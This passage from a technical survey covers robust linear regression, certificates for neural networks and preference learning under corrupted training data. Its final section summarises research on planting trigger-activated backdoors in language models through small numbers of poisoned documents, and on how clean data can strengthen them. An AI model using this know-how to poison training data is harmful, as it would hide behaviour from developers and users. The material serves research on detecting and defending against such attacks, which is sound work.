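to the variance. If the learner knows only that the clean variance is below some constant, the adversary can hide a shift of order $\sqrt\alpha$. If the learner knows the clean variance to within $\alpha\log(1/\alpha)$, the largest hidden shift is of order $\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$. At 1 percent corruption, these are 0.1 and 0.02.

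The better rate thus requires accurate knowledge of the covariance. With clean features, a learner can estimate it from a number of points proportional to $p$. With corrupted features, fast methods have usually needed about $p^2$, because they must also detect false points that distort the covariance estimate. (These extra points need no labels, which can make them much cheaper to collect.)

A learner can avoid estimating the covariance, but its error is then larger. How much larger depends on the *condition number* $\kappa$, the ratio of the features' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. If the largest variance is 1, the gradient can be as small as $\|w - w^*\|_2/\kappa$, while a robust estimate of the gradient has error of order $\sqrt\alpha\,\|w - w^*\|_2$, even without dense noise. Robust gradient descent therefore needs $\sqrt\alpha\,\kappa$ to be small, which for $\kappa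 = 100$ means fewer than one false point in 10,000.

An algorithm from 2021 weakens this condition by measuring error in the predictions instead of in the coefficients. It alternates between fitting the points and filtering out those that distort the gradient, and it only requires $\alpha\kappa$ to be small. With $\kappa = 100$, this allows up to one false point in 100, again ignoring constants. The original analysis required about $p^2$ data points, but Adil and colleagues proved in May 2026 that about $p/\alpha^4$ are enough for normally distributed features.

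Their improvement comes from a single step of the proof. That step must show that, for every direction $u$, the vectors $(x_i \cdot u)\,x_i$ have bounded variance once the learner ignores a few extreme points. The proof must cover exponentially many directions, so the probability of failure in each must be exponentially small in $p$. The earlier argument gave a failure probability of about $e^{-n/p}$, which is small enough only when $n$ is at least of order $p^2$. Adil and colleagues treat the part of $x_i$ along $u$ separately from the independent part perpendicular to it, which makes the failure probability small enough when $n$ is only proportional to $p$.

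| Method for normal features | Covariance | Data points, up to logarithms | Prediction error, up to constants | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression depth | unknown | $p/\alpha^2$ | $\sigma\alpha$ | exponential time |
| Filtering $y_ix_i$ | known | $p/\alpha^2$ | $\sigma\alpha\log(1/\alpha)$ | polynomial time, but not near-linear |
| Estimating the covariance first | unknown | $p^2/\alpha^2$ | $\sigma\alpha\log(1/\alpha)$ | polynomial time, but not near-linear |
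| Robust gradient descent | unknown | $p/\alpha$ | $\sigma\kappa\sqrt\alpha$ | small $\alpha\kappa^2$ |
| Alternating fit and filter, 2021 analysis | unknown | $p^2/\alpha^3 + p/\alpha^4$ | $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha\kappa}$ | small $\alpha\kappa$ |
| Alternating fit and filter, 2026 analysis | unknown | $p/\alpha^4$ | $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha\kappa}$ | small $\alpha\kappa$ |

The result of Adil and colleagues matters most when there are many features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their alternating method needs less data than estimating the covariance first ($p/\alpha^4$ samples rather than $p^2/\alpha^2$) only if $p$ exceeds $1/\alpha^2$, which is 10,000 features at 1 percent corruption. With fewer features, estimating the covariance first takes less data and gives a smaller error. The alternating method is still faster on a dataset of a given size, since its running time is about $np\sqrt\kappa/\alpha$.

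If the covariance is known to be well-conditioned but otherwise unknown, filtered Huber regression is another option. Its error is of order $\sigma\sqrt\alpha$ with about $p/\alpha$ points, up to logarithms.

### Lower bounds that rely on false features

Adil and colleagues also give evidence that no fast method can do much better with so little data. They show that when $\alpha\kappa$ is small, a statistical query algorithm with error well below $\sqrt{\alpha\kappa}$ needs either exponentially many queries or a query so precise that simulating it takes about $p^2$ data points. This extends the 2018 bound of Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, which covered only bounded $\kappa$.

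The number of points in the new bound is of order $p^2/(\sqrt\kappa\,e^{O(1/\alpha)})$. The exponential factor makes the bound very weak for small $\alpha$. If the constant in the exponent were 1, the factor at 1 percent corruption would be about $10^{43}$. The bound is therefore informative for large $p$ only when $\alpha$ is at least of order $1/\log p$.

A second result covers larger $\alpha\kappa$, where no known fast method with so few points is proven to beat the answer $\hat w = 0$. It concerns tests that compute a *low-degree polynomial* of the data, a class that includes many methods based on eigenvalues. Such tests can't detect any relation between features and labels in the hard case unless the number of data points is at least about

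$$\min\left(p\,\alpha^2\kappa^2,\; \alpha^2p^2\right),$$

up to logarithms. With a million features, 1 percent corruption and $\kappa = 1{,}000$, this is 100 million points, or 100 per feature. Adil and colleagues show that a fast regression method with a small enough error would also solve the detection problem. A recent covariance estimator nearly matches the $\alpha^2p^2$ part, but for $\kappa$ below $\sqrt p$, it is unknown whether a fast method can match the smaller expression.

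Both lower bounds need corrupted features. In the construction for the second, the clean features have variance $1/\kappa$ in a hidden direction $v$ and variance 1 in all others. The adversary adds false points with a variance $V$ along $v$ that makes the mixture look ordinary:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\kappa} + \alpha V = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V \approx \frac1\alpha \quad\text{for large } \kappa.$$

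The false points also have the opposite correlation between $x \cdot v$ and the label, which cancels the correlation in the clean data. The first three moments then match those of data in which features and labels are unrelated. The cancellation requires $\alpha\kappa \ge 1-\alpha$. The statistical query bound uses a more complicated version, in which the adversary adjusts the feature distribution for each label value.

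An adversary that can change only labels can't do this, since the features would still show the small variance along $v$. Whitening also leaves the predictions of unpenalized L1 and Huber regression unchanged, so the bounds on their prediction error under label-only corruption don't depend on the condition number.

When only the labels are corrupted and the features are normal, the 23.9 percent threshold of L1 regression holds for every invertible covariance. The largest prediction error of Huber regression, about $0.07\sigma$ at 1 percent corruption, is also the same for every such covariance. The number of data points needed grows only in proportion to $p$. At the same 1 percent corruption with $\kappa = 100$, the rate for the fast whole-point method, $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha\kappa}$, is a constant times $\sigma$, and its theorem may not apply because $\alpha\kappa = 1$. A learner who can ensure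 that the features are genuine therefore avoids both the $p^2$ data points and the dependence on $\kappa$.

### Single entries that are missing or false

The strong contamination model treats each data point as either entirely correct or entirely corrupted. In many datasets, however, each feature comes from a separate sensor or survey question, and faults affect single entries. *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary inspect the data and change each feature, as well as the label, on up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the points. Since the adversary can choose different points for each feature, it can corrupt features in up to a fraction $\alpha p$ of the points, where $p$ is the number of features. With 1 percent corruption and 100 features, that could be every point.

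The table below gives the smallest possible error, up to constants, for uncorrelated standard normal features and unlimited data, when the length of $w^*$ is at least $\sigma$.

| Corruption per feature | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|
| Below about $1/p$ | the smaller of $\alpha p\sigma$ and $\alpha\sqrt p\,\lVert w^*\rVert_2$ |
| Between about $1/p$ and $4/\sqrt p$ | $\alpha\sqrt p\,\lVert w^*\rVert_2$ |
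| Above $4/\sqrt p$ | $\lVert w^*\rVert_2$, no better than always answering 0 |

With 10,000 features, estimation becomes hopeless at 4 percent corruption per feature. To see where $\sqrt p$ comes from, suppose there is no noise and the coefficients are either all 1 or all $-1$. The features of a point then add up to its label $y$ in the first case and to $-y$ in the second. A typical label has size $\sqrt p$, so to make one case look like the other, the adversary must change the sum by about $2\sqrt p$, or about $2/\sqrt p$ per feature. The adversary can hide such a small shift in a normal variable by changing its value on a fraction of points of order $1/\sqrt p$.

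Neither this argument nor any of the lower bounds that Diakonikolas and colleagues prove for this model requires corrupting the labels. The bounds also hold if the adversary only deletes entries, while fast algorithms achieve the errors in the table even when the adversary replaces entries and the learner doesn't know which. Knowing which entries are bad therefore does not improve the best possible error by more than a constant factor.

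The error here depends on the length of $w^*$ even without dense noise, unlike the error floors for false labels or whole false points. With whole false points, the learner can remove this dependence by subtracting its current predictions from the labels and fitting what remains. But each prediction uses all $p$ features, so when individual entries are false, a single false entry corrupts the prediction. Subtracting the predictions could then raise the share of false labels from $\alpha$ to $\alpha p$ in one step.

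## Comparison with robustness methods for neural networks

In every method so far, the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. A neural network instead passes the features through layers of adjustable weights, often millions or billions of them, and training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss. Research on robust networks shares much of its vocabulary with robust regression, but the guarantees often differ in what the adversary changes and when, the unit of the adversary's budget, what stays protected, and what the proof assumes.

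| Approach | What the adversary changes | Unit of the budget | What the guarantee covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 regression | labels, before training | fraction of all labels | distance from the true coefficients | features spread influence over many points |
| Adversarial training | inputs, after training | distance per input | nothing in general | later attacks resemble those used in training |
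| Randomized smoothing | inputs, after training | distance per input | one prediction stays the same | most noisy copies of the input get the same answer |
| Label-flip certificates | labels, before training | number of labels | one prediction stays the same | genuine features |
| Networks trained with β-divergences | labels, before training | fraction of all labels | the fit stays finite | false labels lie extremely far away |

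### Changes to test inputs

A network that classifies photographs well can misclassify one after a change to its pixels too small for a person to notice, even if the training data is correct. The adversary acts only once the model is in use, and it can move each input by no more than a set distance.

Adversarial training prepares a model for such changes. For each training example, the learner searches for the change of length at most $\rho$ that raises the loss most, then takes a training step on the changed input with its original label. For a linear model with squared loss, the search has an exact answer:

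$$\max_{\|d\|_2 \le \rho}\bigl(y - (x+d)\cdot w\bigr)^2 = \bigl(|y - x\cdot w| + \rho\|w\|_2\bigr)^2.$$

This formula uses the label $y$ as the learner received it, and the square does not limit the influence of a false label. In the running example with 5 percent of the labels set to 0, adversarial training with $\rho = 0.1$ gives a slope of 0.73, while ordinary least squares gives 0.72. Raising a single label without limit still ruins the fit, because it moves the slope arbitrarily far if the point has $|x| > \rho$ and forces the slope to 0 otherwise.

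Randomized smoothing comes with a proof. The learner adds normal noise with standard deviation $s$ to a test input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose that answer has a share $p$ of the copies. Moving the input by a distance $d$ can reduce the share at most to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac ds\right),$$

so the answer keeps its majority as long as $d < s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, no change shorter than 0.64 can alter the prediction.

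Smoothing doesn't help against false training labels either. For linear regression, the average of $(x + \text{noise})\cdot w$ is $x \cdot w$, so smoothing doesn't change the wrong slope of 0.72. For a classifier, the certificate applies equally to a wrong answer that the model learned from false labels.

### Certificates against flipped labels

The closest relatives of the regression guarantees concern classifiers whose training labels an adversary has flipped from one class to another. For a given test input, a certificate gives a number $r$ such that no choice of $r$ flips changes the prediction. A learner can compute it from the labels it actually has. If at most $r$ of them are false, the correct labels would have led to the same prediction. (That prediction may still be wrong.)

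One method applies smoothing to the training labels. The learner makes many copies of the training set, flips each label in each copy with probability $q$, trains a classifier on every copy and lets them vote. If the adversary flips $r$ labels, the noisy copies differ in distribution only at those $r$ positions. The number of positions where a noisy copy agrees with the original labels now averages $qr$ instead of $(1-q)r$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{rq(1-q)}$ in both cases. For a two-class problem, an answer with a share $p$ of the votes therefore keeps its majority as long as, approximately,

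$$r < \left(\frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{1-2q}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\right)^2.$$

At $p = 0.99$, this allows about 32 flips for $q = 0.4$ and 134 for $q = 0.45$. The formula doesn't include the sample size, but with a larger sample the learner can use noisier labels and still get a clear vote.

A second method, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, splits the training data into separate parts without using the labels and trains one model on each part. A false label can then affect only one model's vote. If 700 of 1,000 models vote for one class and 200 for the runner-up, each flipped label closes the gap by at most two votes, so 249 flipped labels cannot change the result. Sasai and Fujisawa estimate the noise level with a median of block averages, which likewise limits each false label to one block. The drawback of Levine and Feizi's method is that each model trains on little data. CIFAR-10, a standard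 dataset, has 50,000 small training photographs, so splitting it into 1,000 parts leaves 50 for each model.

This count assumes that a single flip is enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead use the smallest number of flips that changes each model's vote. Finding the fewest flips that overturn the ensemble's vote is then a knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly at this size.

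To get the number for each model, they use a kernel approximation. As the layers of a network become wider, training it approaches a simpler method in which a fixed function $Q(t, x_i)$ measures the similarity between a test input $t$ and each training input. With strong enough regularization, one version of this method, the support vector machine, gives every training point the same weight whatever the labels are. For two classes coded as plus and minus 1, the prediction is the sign of

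$$\sum_i y_i\,Q(t, x_i).$$

Suppose the sum is positive. Flipping label $i$ lowers it by twice that label's contribution, so the adversary should flip the labels with the largest contributions. No $r$ flips can change the prediction exactly when the $r$ largest contributions add up to less than half of the sum. This condition closely resembles the one for L1 regression, with similarity to the test input in place of $|x_i \cdot v|$.

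The table shows how many label flips the voting method withstands for half of the correctly classified test images. The base models here are kernel regressions. MNIST is a set of 60,000 handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Few parts | Many parts | Better result as a share of the training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 flips with 10 parts | 173 with 1,000 parts | 0.44% |
| MNIST | 356 flips with 12 parts | 82 with 1,200 parts | 0.59% |

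Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify some CIFAR-10 predictions at 1,000 label flips, or 2 percent of the labels, using a single support vector machine and no voting. Levine and Feizi certified none beyond 500 flips in their evaluation. Splitting the data can therefore lose robustness that the base model already had.

These certificates are exact for infinitely wide networks. The output of a network whose narrowest layer has width $m$ can differ from the infinite-width output by an amount of order $\log m/\sqrt m$, with high probability. In the CIFAR-10 result, the certified network has no nonlinear step, so it amounts to a linear classifier on features that another network learned without labels. The two-class form of this classifier predicts with the sum of the vectors $y_i x_i$. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart robustly estimate the average of such vectors for regression.

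*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) covers adversaries that also change the training inputs by a limited distance, or change training and test inputs together. In distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, it certifies correct predictions for more than 45 percent of test images when 2 percent of the training data are poisoned, while an earlier method gives no useful certificate beyond 0.5 percent poisoning. A rule that ignores the training data and always answers "1" would have a certified accuracy of about 50 percent.

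Certified fractions of 2 percent are not directly comparable with the 23.9 percent threshold for L1 regression, because the two rest on different assumptions and guarantee different things. The regression threshold assumes normal features and concerns how far the coefficients can move. A label-flip certificate assumes nothing about the distribution of the features and holds for the given dataset, much like the bound that Rubinstein and Hopkins compute, but each test input needs its own certificate.

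### A breakdown point for regression networks

Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, prove a guarantee that looks much more like the classical ones. They train a network on numerical labels with a loss that depends on a setting $\beta$ between 0 and 1. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the fraction of points that TORRENT discards.) For normal noise with estimated standard deviation $s$, a label with residual $r$ pulls on the fit in proportion to

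$$r\,e^{-\beta r^2/2s^2}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is least squares. For $\beta > 0$, a label's pull on the fit increases until its residual $r$ reaches $s/\sqrt\beta$, then falls towards zero. With $\beta = 0.5$, a label five standard deviations from the prediction has about 1 percent of the maximum pull, whereas in Huber regression it would have the maximum. The algorithm alternates between updating the network's weights and updating $s$.

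Their theorem gives an asymptotic breakdown point of one half for every $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1, and of zero for least squares. Four restrictions matter for the comparison with regression:

- The corruption rate is the same at every feature value, so the adversary can't concentrate on influential points.
- The false labels must run off to infinity. Labels set to 0, as in the running example, are not covered.
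- Avoiding breakdown means only that the predictions and the noise estimate stay finite.
- The theorem concerns the exact minimum of an idealized loss that averages over all possible labels at each feature value. The algorithm provably reaches only a stationary point, where small steps no longer help.

The stated conditions also allow an exception. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the correct labels have noise with standard deviation 1. The adversary replaces a random 45 percent of the labels with the true prediction plus a huge constant and noise with standard deviation 0.1. A network can fit these labels by raising all its predictions by that constant. Leaving out a term that never changes, the loss is then about $-0.2$, while the best value near the true function is about $-0.06$. The minimum is therefore at the fit to the false labels, however far away they are, because a tight fit to a large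 minority gives a lower loss than a loose fit to the majority.

As the scatter shrinks, the share of labels the adversary needs to corrupt falls towards $\beta/(1+\beta)^{3/2}$, which is 35 percent at $\beta = 1$, 27 percent at $\beta = 0.5$ and 9 percent at $\beta = 0.1$. A high enough lower limit on $s$ would prevent this. Ghosh and Jana require a positive limit and use 0.001 in their experiments, where the true noise level is between 0.01 and 1. They corrupt up to 30 percent of the points at random, and their method predicts better than the alternatives in most settings.

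### Why a high loss may not reveal a false label

People have also applied TORRENT's loop of refitting and discarding to neural networks. But a large network can fit every label, including the false ones. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which networks fit all the labels even when some were randomly corrupted, and concludes that networks do not inherently distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones.

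The problem already appears in linear regression as the number of features $p$ approaches the number of points $n$. Adding $b$ to one label changes that point's least-squares residual by $(1-h)b$ and its fitted value by $hb$, where $h$ is the point's *leverage*, a number between 0 and 1 that averages $p/n$. Suppose a random 5 percent of the labels are off by $b$ with random signs, there is no dense noise, and every point has about average leverage.

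| $p/n$ | Average residual of a false label | Typical residual of a correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0.99b$ | $0.02b$ |
| 0.5 | $0.50b$ | $0.11b$ |
| 0.9 | $0.10b$ | $0.07b$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $p/n = 0.9$, the residuals of clean and corrupted points overlap heavily, and once $p = n$ residuals can no longer be used to rank the points. TORRENT's proof fails at a smaller $p$, because the kept points cannot determine the coefficients once $p$ exceeds their number.

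A different loss doesn't solve this. On a finite sample, the β-divergence loss is also smallest when every residual is zero, so a network that can fit all the labels minimizes it by memorizing them, including the false ones. The theorem doesn't apply here because its idealized loss averages over many labels at each feature value, while a real dataset usually has only one.

Practical methods discard examples with high loss early in training, when a network has usually learned patterns that many examples share but has not yet memorized isolated false labels. This can work well on random errors, but false labels that follow a simple rule can also have low loss early on, and correct labels on rare inputs can have high loss. Ghosh and Jana note that trimming for general networks still lacks a comprehensive theory.

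### Corrupted human preferences

Developers often train language models on comparisons in which a person reads two responses and picks the better one. Under the standard model of these choices, each response has a reward, and the person prefers the first response with probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the first response's reward minus the second's. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting the weights is *logistic regression* on the difference $v_i$ between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$.

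The labels now take only two values, so an adversary can't make one enormous. The usual logistic loss also limits the gradient from each comparison to a norm of at most $\|v_i\|$. In this respect, ordinary preference training resembles L1 regression more than least squares.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, lower the limit on each comparison's pull with the same device as the shift form of Huber regression. They add a correction to each reward difference $m$, measured in favour of the recorded choice, and penalize the correction's absolute size with weight $\lambda$ below 1. When $m$ is below $\log(1/\lambda - 1)$, the best correction raises it to that value, which limits the pull to $\lambda$ instead of 1. Their method did better than standard training on simulated robots and, with a 7-billion-parameter language model,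 on dialogue and summarization.

Their theorem supports the method less than the experiments do. It sets the penalty so high that the best correction is zero for every comparison, so the bound applies equally to ordinary maximum likelihood. It also assumes that each corruption shifts the reward difference by a bounded amount, which excludes an adversary that dictates the outcome of a comparison, because that would require an infinite shift. The error vanishes only if the corrupted share goes to zero as the data grow.

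Filtering by features instead of residuals also carries over from regression. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. For models that are linear in fixed features up to normalization, flipping a comparison changes its contribution to the gradient by a fixed multiple of $v_i$, whatever the current parameters are. The learner can therefore rank the comparisons by the length of $v_i$ before training and remove the $K$ that could do the most harm, without guessing which labels are false. Here $K$ is an assumed upper bound on the number of flips.

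Yang and colleagues bound the resulting error in the gradient by a term of order $K/N$ for $N$ comparisons. The error comes partly from correct comparisons that the learner discarded and partly from flips among those it kept. But their bound is larger than the bound without trimming, which is the sum of the $K$ largest possible changes divided by $N$, so whether trimming helps depends on the data and the attack. In their experiments, trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on the comparisons with the greatest potential effect.

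*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) reduces the weight of comparisons in directions where the reward estimate is still uncertain, since a false label does the most harm there. The regression theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the features vary in every direction. Preference data often violate this assumption because people compare only the responses that an earlier model produced.

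In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), an adversary may corrupt a fraction $\alpha$ of the comparisons, including their features. The loss in performance grows almost in proportion to $\alpha$ when the data cover all directions, and like $\alpha^{1/4}$ under a weaker coverage condition. At 1 percent corruption, these rates are about 0.01 and 0.32, up to constants. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends such results to several agents with separate preferences, again starting from the case of full coverage.

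Preferences also have an error floor of their own. Suppose two responses are almost equally good and the adversary can change a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels on that pair. A true preference rate of $\frac12 + \alpha$ and one of $\frac12 - \alpha$ can then both look like an even split, so no method can keep its error in the reward difference below

$$\log\frac{1/2 + \alpha}{1/2 - \alpha} \approx 4\alpha.$$

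At 5 percent this is 0.20, and it grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches one half. The calculation also assumes that a true reward exists, but when annotators honestly disagree, a minority's labels can look exactly like corruption.

### Is a fraction the right measure for large models?

If only the corrupted fraction mattered, an attacker would need proportionally more false data to corrupt a larger training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were meant to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

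About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in fine-tuning existing models, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

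The study covers simple behaviours and models of moderate size. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor in some tests, but the team did not check whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since found that a backdoor planted in the initial training data can persist through clean later training. *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, determines whether an attack during fine-tuning succeeds. Sets that were too small failed even when they made up almost half of the data.

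This fits the regression theory better than it may seem. Consider a feature $z$ that equals 1 on $k$ poisoned points and 0 on all clean points. Suppose the poisoned labels are too high by $b$, the other coefficients are already correct, and the learner adds a penalty $c$ times the square of the coefficient $w_z$. It then minimizes

$$k(b - w_z)^2 + c\,w_z^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w_z = \frac{k}{k + c}\,b.$$

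The total number of points does not appear. Every point that carries information about $w_z$ has a false label, however small a share of the dataset these points make up. The theorems that tolerate a fixed fraction of false labels exclude this case by requiring the clean features to vary in every direction. The rare category in which six false labels out of ten thousand determined a coefficient was a milder version of the same problem.

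*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single training point with corrupted features can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model or a ReLU network while hardly changing performance on clean data. The paper does not examine whether a filter on the features would catch that point.

Adding clean data can make data poisoning more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 poisoned examples linked to the harmless trait of answering in German. These had no effect on their own, but after the team added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the trigger, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when the trigger was present and never otherwise. Similarly, in a small image classifier trained with mislabeled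 digits, adding correctly labeled ones raised the rate of backdoor errors from 10 to 60 percent.

Their explanation is a ridge regression with one feature for the task and one for the trigger. In the poisoned examples the two always occur together, so the data determine only the sum of their coefficients, and the penalty assigns most of the effect to the task. Clean examples show that the task alone does not produce the trait, which leaves the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones of the same task, the share of the trait that the trigger produces is

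$$\frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)},$$

where $a$ and $c$ are the strengths of the penalty on the task and trigger coefficients. With their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the share rises from 3 percent to 76 percent as the clean examples increase from none to 100,000. In regression, data that separate the features normally protect the learner. Here they make the false coefficient identifiable.

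The model predicts the general shape correctly but not the details. For a fixed total of 30,000 examples, it predicts that the effect peaks with equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, but in the experiment the effect peaked at 30 percent poisoned. It also does not account for why a large enough poisoned set sometimes works alone. Unrelated clean data had a much weaker effect or none, so the similarity of the clean data matters as well as the amount. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore miss its effect in the full dataset.

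The fraction of corrupted data remains the natural measure for average quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different fractions of randomly corrupted text and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted fraction. For a smooth loss with a well-determined minimum, they prove the power is generally 2. This matches regression with normal noise, where a coefficient error of order $\alpha\sigma$ adds a squared prediction error of order $\alpha^2\sigma^2$.

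The measured powers were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and training time. To give a possible explanation, the paper solves a regression with heavy-tailed features. The learner limits extreme values, which removes some genuine information along with the poison. If the squared size of a feature vector exceeds $t$ times its base value with probability $t^{-q}$, the power is $q/(q+2)$ when the number of features grows in proportion to the data, and $2 - 2/q$ when data are plentiful. For $q = 4$, reducing the corrupted share tenfold would cut the extra error by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second.
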